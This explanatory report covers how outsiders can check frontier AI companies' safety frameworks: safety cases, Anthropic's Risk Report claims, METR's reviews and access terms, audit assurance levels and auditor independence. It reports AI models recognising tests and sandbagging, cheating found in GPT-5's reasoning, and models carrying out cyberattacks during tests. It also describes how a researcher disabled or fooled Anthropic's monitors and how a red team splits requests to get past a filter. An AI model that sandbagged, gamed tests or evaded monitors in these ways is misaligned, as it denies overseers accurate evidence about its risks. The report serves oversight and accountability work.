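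According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the first published version of Anthropic's reporting policy covered only breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic said that other policies that weren't yet public dealt with other misconduct. An engineer might report a disabled filter as a breach of the law or of a customer's contract, so a reviewer should ask for the records from every reporting channel. The reviewer should read the reports the company dismissed as well as those it upheld, and check what the investigators did.

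A log may be empty because the company follows its framework, because staff are afraid to report breaches, or because they don't know the channel exists. The reviewer can send employees an anonymous survey asking whether they know how to report a breach and whether they would. If most of Larkmoor's engineers have never heard of the channel, the lack of reports is no evidence that the filter stayed on.

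## Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Suppose Larkmoor passes its compliance review, but its red team can still get past the filter by splitting a forbidden request into parts. Following the framework hasn't made anyone much safer. To find faults like this, an adequacy reviewer reads the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, asks what evidence supports each claim, repeats tests where possible, and looks for what the company left out.

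### How a safety case works

Outsiders can judge safeguards much more easily when a company writes its argument as a safety case. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not lead to a catastrophe", and breaks it into narrower claims, often one for each hazard. It continues until each claim is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have used them since.

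A developer should give an argument for why its evidence supports its claim. Suppose Larkmoor claims that customers can't get weapons help, and cites as evidence that its filter stopped 99% of 5,000 test requests. The argument would have to explain why those requests resemble what a determined attacker would send. Anyone who tried to write that explanation would notice that none of the tests split a request into pieces, as an attacker might.

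*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that a published template for hacking risks puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI developers for starting their safety cases too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing it against bird strikes is only one of many later checks. Safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers didn't find it doing anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues think no other safety-critical industry would accept this. They want developers to begin the case before training, keep a log of hazards, and update the case until they retire the model.

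They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. To a safety engineer, a hazard is any potential source of harm. One influential paper on AI safety cases considers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that has learned the wrong goal is already a hazard by the engineers' definition, but a developer using the paper's narrower one might ignore it until it could cause a disaster.

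Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that someone writes only to justify a decision already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about frontier AI and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. Some researchers suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Even so, trying to write a risk case is an easy way for an outsider to find weak steps in a company's argument.

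It is less clear how far the engineers' methods will transfer to AI. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but AI developers often can't explain how a change in training affected a model's goals. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to such systems, and their example covers only two hazards. Developers may have to rely on testing more than aircraft makers do, but they can still keep the case up to date and record the choices they made before testing.

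### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. The section on misalignment, which is the closest to a safety case, mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a more capable unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

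An outsider can turn each of Anthropic's claims into a question:

| Anthropic's claim | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Could a model hide these abilities during tests? |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Which incidents did Anthropic count? |
| 3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Would the tests have found it? |
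| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Which contexts did the testers try? |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Has anyone tried to defeat them? |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | How much protection is left if claim 3 is wrong? |
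| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Who searched for other threats? |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Which insiders could do it? |

Some of these claims matter more than others. If a model had hidden goals that affected everything it did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would only be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If that means a 60% chance, the safeguards reduce this part of the risk by a factor of 2.5. Any further reduction has to come from claims 1 and 3, so a reviewer with little time should start with those two.

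Anthropic supports claim 3 with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these, "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

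Combining evidence in this way is reasonable if the four could only be wrong for different reasons. But if earlier models behaved well because they recognised the tests, and the new models do the same, then both the track record and the new assessment are misleading. As an invented example, suppose three barriers to catastrophe each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If there is also a 5% chance of a single flaw that defeats all three, the total is:

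$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.051$$

This is about 51 times higher. Finding an assumption that several claims share can therefore matter more than correcting any one estimate.

Anthropic updated the argument for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November by describing what had changed since the previous assessment. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the model's greater abilities weakened claims 1, 3 and 4, but that Anthropic kept its conclusions because it thought it had more than enough evidence for them. He finds the format useful but worries that people will excuse each small change and keep an argument that no longer holds. If five updates each raised the risk by half, the final risk would be about 7.6 times the original. A reviewer should periodically reassess the whole argument from the beginning.

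### Testing the evidence

Claim 5 depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring of its own models, which METR has tested from inside the company. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks there acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

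A reviewer should note that this conclusion depends on models having to plan in text that the monitors can read. If a later model could plan an attack without writing anything down, the researcher's success would be a better guide to the risk.

METR has also assessed other companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company go rogue. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model in 2025. The review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. A company's answers are weaker evidence than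 a test, but they give later reviewers specific claims to check.

### Looking for what is missing

Checking every claim in a risk report won't reveal a danger the company left out. Anthropic's February report, for example, didn't mention the contractor platforms that had no biological weapons filters, so nobody reading only the report could have known those platforms existed.

Some omissions are easier to spot because the company discloses them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet assessed another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. An outsider can ask for that assessment later.

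To find undisclosed omissions, a reviewer needs records that the company didn't prepare for the review, such as the full list of tests it ran, its incident log, and reports from customers or government testers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic volunteered so many of its own mistakes, but only on the assumption that it hadn't left out the worst ones.

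### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk arguments in October 2025. The first, covered in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was Anthropic's case that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Four more reviews followed in 2026:

| Date | Subject | What METR worked from | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
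| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Models that recognise tests may weaken the alignment evidence |
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and unpublished material | The report doesn't adequately support its "very low" rating |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk is low, but the methodology is questionable |
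| 5 November | Automated research, August report | The internal version and extensive company data | Risk is low, but the models may have crossed the early-warning threshold |

The May finding in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is more about the quality of the report's argument than the level of danger. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, but nobody should rely on it until it has better support. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews together, so readers can see what difference the changes made.

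The October reviewers had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but not whether the description was accurate. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm the evidence.

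For the November review, METR had far more access. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results:

- By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
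- On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- About 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

METR gave little weight to informal staff polls in which employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR also had doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

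Readers can't settle these doubts themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

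### Low risk, but possibly past the threshold

In August, Anthropic concluded that AI wasn't yet doubling the pace of its progress, so its research threshold remained unmet, though it was less confident of this than before. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' findings, saying it "looks like" Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

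An early-warning threshold works only if models cross it while the risk is still low, so evidence of low risk doesn't show whether they have crossed it.

A developer also needs a stronger argument once its models cross the threshold. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a developer's first case about misalignment can be fairly simple and rely on what its models can't do. Once models can automate or dramatically accelerate research, the recommendations call for very high standards of evidence, including an analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. If the July models had crossed the threshold, a reviewer should have held the August report to this higher standard.

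A precautionary rule also has to specify how likely a threshold crossing must be before the company acts. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. It tested the estimate by recalculating the trend 100 times, and 32 of the results showed progress at least doubling in speed. Anthropic concluded that its internal use of the model wasn't doubling the pace of progress. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could say this with confidence, given those numbers.

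If the 32 results mean a 32% chance of a crossing, Anthropic's conclusion was more likely right than wrong. But acting as though the threshold has been crossed is the better bet whenever a missed crossing is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm:

$$\frac{C_{\text{missed crossing}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}} > \frac{1 - 0.32}{0.32} \approx 2.1$$

A false alarm here would mean extra logging, monitoring and outside review, so a ratio above 2.1 is easy to accept. The 32% accounts only for statistical error in the trend, not the doubts about the index or the baseline.

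Anthropic determined the next day that it had met the threshold, but it based this on future models, so the dispute over the July models remained unsettled. That dispute exposes a gap in the policy, which requires no action when a reviewer finds that the threshold has plausibly been crossed. A stricter rule would treat the threshold as crossed until the company had answered the reviewer's reasons.

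### What Anthropic's policy asks of reviewers

Under Anthropic's current policy, an external reviewer of a Risk Report must address four things:

1. whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
2. how strong its reasoning and analysis are
3. which key claims the reviewer disagrees with, and why
4. what else would reduce the risks

The reviewer must also describe the general scope of the redactions and assess whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them are convincing and whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's. The reviewer must also disclose whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement with Anthropic. This is especially useful because readers then know when they are missing part of a dispute.

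None of the four requires any testing, so a reviewer could cover them all by reading carefully, as the October reviewers did, without finding out whether the monitors work.

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

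In August, Anthropic had concluded that no model crossed the threshold, so the policy didn't require METR's reviews. This trigger is circular because the policy guarantees an outside review only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, even though an outsider might be the one to discover the crossing.

The November determination doesn't fully solve the problem. It rests on expected future models, so Anthropic could still argue that none of its existing models is highly capable yet. On that narrow reading, Anthropic could heavily redact its next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, without needing an external review. A better trigger would be any credible finding, from inside or outside the company, that a crossing is plausible.

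### Models that recognise tests

The adequacy of safeguards is harder to judge if models behave differently when they notice a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe. A model might also "sandbag", or perform worse on purpose, to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

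Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models treat an audit as a test and let this influence a choice, by examining signals inside the models. It found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the models' behaviour. The audit results may still be sound if the models only answered more formally, but not if they hid something.

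Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden harmful goals. Harmless models pass the alignment tests 90% of the time, and harmful ones pass 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance of hidden goals is:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 2.4\%$$

If a harmful model recognises the tests half the time, and passes as often as a harmless one when it does, its overall pass rate rises to 55%. The chance that a model that passes is harmful is then 6.4%. If a harmful model always recognises the tests, that chance stays at 10% and the reviewer learns nothing from them. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, so the reviewer would need different evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use or how its answers change when researchers suppress the internal signs that it has noticed a test.

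### Nobody has defined "enough"

Even with perfect evidence, a reviewer would need a standard for deciding whether the safeguards are enough. British safety regulators use "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a second filter cost Larkmoor $2 million and prevented an expected $1 million in harm, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. The British standard might still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. But the reviewer has to estimate the expected harm first, and for AI catastrophes that estimate is mostly guesswork.

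Companies also don't always specify what result would change their minds. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts with difficult scientific planning, including a task on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the experts would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model hadn't crossed its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what score would have crossed it. A reviewer should ask this before the tests, since afterwards almost any score can look acceptable.

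Reviewers may also disagree. If three reviewers each had a 75% chance of judging a safeguard correctly and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 84% of the time. This is a reason to use several reviewers and to publish any dissent, though reviewers who share training and assumptions will often make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment argument. An outsider can follow up any objections Claude raised, but shouldn't count its approval as an independent opinion, because the argument is about Claude models.

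## Securing access and independence for the reviewer

A model's assessment of its own safety is unreliable, but a human reviewer's can be too, if the reviewer has a conflict of interest or has seen very little of the evidence. Before relying on an outside review, a reader needs to know what the reviewer saw, who could change or stop the report, what the reviewer stood to lose by criticising the company, and what the company has changed since the review.

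### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier AI company state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), on a scale from 1 to 4. The level describes how much confidence the audit supports, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The levels differ mainly in access. Black-box access lets an auditor send requests to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights. Gray-box access falls between the two.

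| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One system, with black-box access and some internal documents | One or more systems, with gray-box access, test logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision, with white-box access to all models | The same, plus the computing hardware, with short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
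| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of what the company says | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to evade the checks |
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months | Years | Continuous |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
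| When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that California counts as large, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue.

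They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR (2025) lists capability tests, an alignment audit and the observed behaviour of released models among Anthropic's evidence. METR also had its own earlier measurements of the models' abilities, but it hadn't collected them for this review.

Applied to a safety framework, the four levels would support roughly these conclusions:

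| | Does it exist? | Is it followed? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | There is a text, and the company says it covers this model | The documents supplied contain no glaring breach | The safeguards on this system survive standard tests |
| AAL-2 | Staff and records confirm that the areas examined use it | The company followed it for the releases examined | The auditor has repeated some of the company's tests and checked most of its safety case |
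| AAL-3 | It covers every major model, including internal ones | The company follows it throughout, barring very sophisticated deception | Every important part of the safety case holds up |
| AAL-4 | No hidden model escapes it | The company follows it, even if some people there are trying hard to cheat | The same, and auditors would quickly notice if a key assumption failed |

No level settles how much risk is acceptable. Even an AAL-4 verdict leaves that decision to someone else.

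At the lower levels, a true finding about one part of a company can mislead readers about the rest. An AAL-1 auditor might correctly find that Larkmoor's public chatbot is well protected, but Larkmoor's researchers may be using a more capable model with no filter, or the weights may be stored on a poorly secured server. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an "abstraction error", and they want auditors to assess whole companies to avoid it.

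### Why nobody can yet rule out deception

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. To rule out fraud, an auditor has to establish that the company's records are accurate and that nothing important is missing from them. The missing item may be tiny, since an employee can switch off a safeguard with one small change or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

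One partial solution is compute accounting, in which the auditor tries to match all the company's computing capacity to known work. Suppose Larkmoor has 100,000 chips that can each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In a year they can do about 1.3 × 10^27. If the records account for 98% of this, the missing 2% is about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold for a frontier model in US state laws. Larkmoor therefore can't have secretly trained a frontier model on these chips. But stripping the safeguards from an existing model takes far less computing, so the missing 2% would be more than enough for that. The calculation also leaves out any chips that Larkmoor rents secretly, which is one reason AAL-4 includes rewards for whistleblowers who report them.

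Companies also have good reasons not to show an auditor everything. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could help because they let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, Larkmoor could prove that a model passed a test without handing over the model. These proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested privacy-preserving audits on protected processors, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

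An auditor who receives everything may still be unable to read it all. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A company could therefore hide something by burying it in millions of pages of logs.

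Until the technical methods improve, auditors can borrow a rule from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference against a company that refuses access without a good reason.

### METR's three sets of terms at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which cites two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later, it announced much more generous terms for METR.

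METR's work at Anthropic that autumn took place under three different arrangements:

| | Review of the internal report | High-access assessment | Embedded staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 20 October | Published 5 November | Announced 15 October |
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report | Data on training, computing and unreleased models, plus staff interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see |
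| Anthropic's control over publication | Veto | Redactions | Limited redactions, with no prior approval |
| What a reader may infer | Whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes | That METR examined evidence for its conclusions, though readers can't check much of it | That METR could look beyond what Anthropic chose to show it, except in a few areas |

A veto matters most because of the reviews it keeps from being published. Suppose reviewers find serious faults in 30 out of 100 reviews, and companies block 20 of those 30. Readers see 80 reviews, 10 of them critical, and conclude that serious faults turn up 12.5% of the time instead of 30%. If companies had to announce each review when it began, readers would notice that 20 were missing. Criticism published despite a veto is easier to believe. For example, METR's October review questioned Anthropic's methodology,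 so Anthropic let at least that criticism through.

Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing passages matter. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. In its pilot study of four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. These disclosures let a reader who trusts METR rely on its conclusions without seeing the redacted text, though this takes a lot of trust when a report is as heavily redacted as the November assessment.

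The third arrangement gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

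If Larkmoor had embedded reviewers on these terms, they could find the setting that switched off the filter for large customers and question the engineer who changed it. But they couldn't read those customers' conversations to see whether anyone had asked for weapons help, and they might never see a lawyer's memo about the breach. Anthropic's terms fall short of AAL-3, under which the auditor can examine any area of concern. Six people also can't watch a whole company, so if they don't mention a subject, they may just not have looked at it.

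Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, but those inspectors work for the regulator, while Anthropic itself chose METR.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic's reason for the restriction is that new reviewers are still learning how its models work and building a relationship with the company. But this means a new reviewer has to earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish criticism of the company without permission.

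### What OpenAI and others have offered

OpenAI's Sam Altman committed to "employee-like access" for evaluators in September. In November OpenAI named four assessors, and Mother Jones found that their terms varied widely and mostly fell short of this:

- **METR** gets access on terms that OpenAI describes only as "agreed". OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would cover less than METR had proposed in October.
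- **Apollo Research** will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.
- **Transluce** can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, gets "deep access" that neither company has defined.

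Mother Jones has its own conflict of interest because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but it quotes the assessors' announcements for several of these limits.

Being able to choose the interviewees is particularly useful to a company with something to hide. Suppose three of Larkmoor's 60 engineers know about the disabled filter. A reviewer who interviews ten engineers at random has a 43% chance of meeting at least one of the three, but Larkmoor can reduce that chance to zero if it picks the ten itself.

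OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. The company redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. It has also allowed at least one demanding test. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

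Staff also need to feel safe talking to reviewers. OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, reviewers will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

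Google and Meta have so far been less clear about what they would accept, though both took part in METR's pilot study. Both also signed the White House Accord, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. Governments can provide reviewers who don't need a company's business, but governments face political constraints. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked US companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

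### Who pays and who chooses

An auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result. But Brundage and colleagues don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Accounting firms have had this problem for decades. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, for example, its auditors depended heavily on a few large clients.

Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once that client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that worked only for frontier AI companies would struggle to comply. With five clients paying equal fees, each would provide 20% of its income. It would need at least seven such clients to get each below 15%, and eleven to get each below 10%. AI audit firms may therefore need a higher limit or other work, though not consulting for the companies they audit.

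Someone other than the audited developer could pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on all developers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer has little reason to care about damage its policy doesn't cover, and a policy would cover almost none of the damage from a pandemic. A levy avoids that problem and also keeps the auditor's fee from depending on any one company's goodwill, though someone still has to assign the auditors. There is little evidence about which model works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose one, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

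Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit or used to work there. Excluding them all might leave too few reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation. They propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company and requiring the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. If a long wait would shut out someone with rare skills, that person could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such ties.

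A reviewer who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for continued access. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but it still can't study Anthropic's unreleased models unless Anthropic lets it in. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that their decisions had been influenced by the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents.

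More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A legal right to access, like the one Illinois will give auditors, would help more than a company's promise, which the company could withdraw after a critical report. But Illinois still lets the company choose its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for the most lenient terms, and an oversight body that inspects auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation. They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal.

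### The industry's more cautious position

AI companies have legitimate reasons to limit outside access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". It says they can complement but not replace a company's internal safety work and governance, and it leaves the timing and depth of each assessment to the developer.

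The Frontier Model Forum describes three roles for outsiders: confirming the company's own tests, for example by repeating them; testing the same claims with their own methods; and lending the company expertise and extra staff. Only the first two provide a check on the company. A virologist whom Larkmoor hires to write its biology questions may improve the test without auditing it.

The forum's practical objections are reasonable. Qualified assessors are scarce, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and repeating them exactly may require trade secrets or equipment that the company can't safely share. Hackers can also target reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to publicly available models and one in which they probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a breach could do more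 harm as evaluators see more of it.

Companies are considering precautions that could weaken the reviews. According to Reuters, these include having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An engineer is less likely to report a disabled filter if her employer's observer is in the room, and METR has asked for private interviews. A ban on simultaneous work would protect trade secrets, but with so few evaluators it would also make companies harder to compare. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting, file logs and secure rooms, which would protect secrets without a company observer in interviews.

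The forum's position is weakest on who decides when an outside review is appropriate. If the developer decides, it can skip the review when it most expects bad news. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, though. The forum represents companies that would face the audits, while several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry them out.

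### When a finding expires

Even a fully independent reviewer with excellent access can vouch only for what they examined. Suppose Larkmoor has a 5% chance each week of changing something that matters to an audit's conclusion. The chance that it has made no such change is about 51% after 13 weeks and 26% after 26 weeks. Someone relying on a yearly audit six months after it was completed would probably be relying on an outdated finding.

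Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should trigger a review of its own. Settings and filters can change in minutes, so they need continuous automated monitoring.

They also want every finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the ways customers can reach the model. If any of these conditions changes, the finding should be suspended automatically until someone has reviewed the change. For Larkmoor, a new model version would suspend the finding about dangerous capabilities, and an exemption for one large customer would suspend the finding that the filter covers every conversation. If Larkmoor appointed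 a new safety officer, an interview might be enough.

A change to the company's argument can also trigger another review. METR promised a further review of Anthropic's February report on automated research if the company's revisions materially affected METR's opinion.

Outsiders may not know that a condition has changed. Researchers are developing ways to detect altered weights from a model's answers, but they have done little work on detecting changes to filters or to the standing instructions a company gives its model. For now, an auditor usually has to get direct access to the company's settings or rely on the company to report such changes.

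There is also no agreement on how large a change must be to require a new review. If every small update required one, the auditors would never finish, but if the company decided case by case, it could call any awkward change minor. Larkmoor and its auditor should therefore agree on a list of changes that require a new review before the audit begins, and publish it with the findings. A customer who learns that the filter has changed can then tell whether the verdict still applies.
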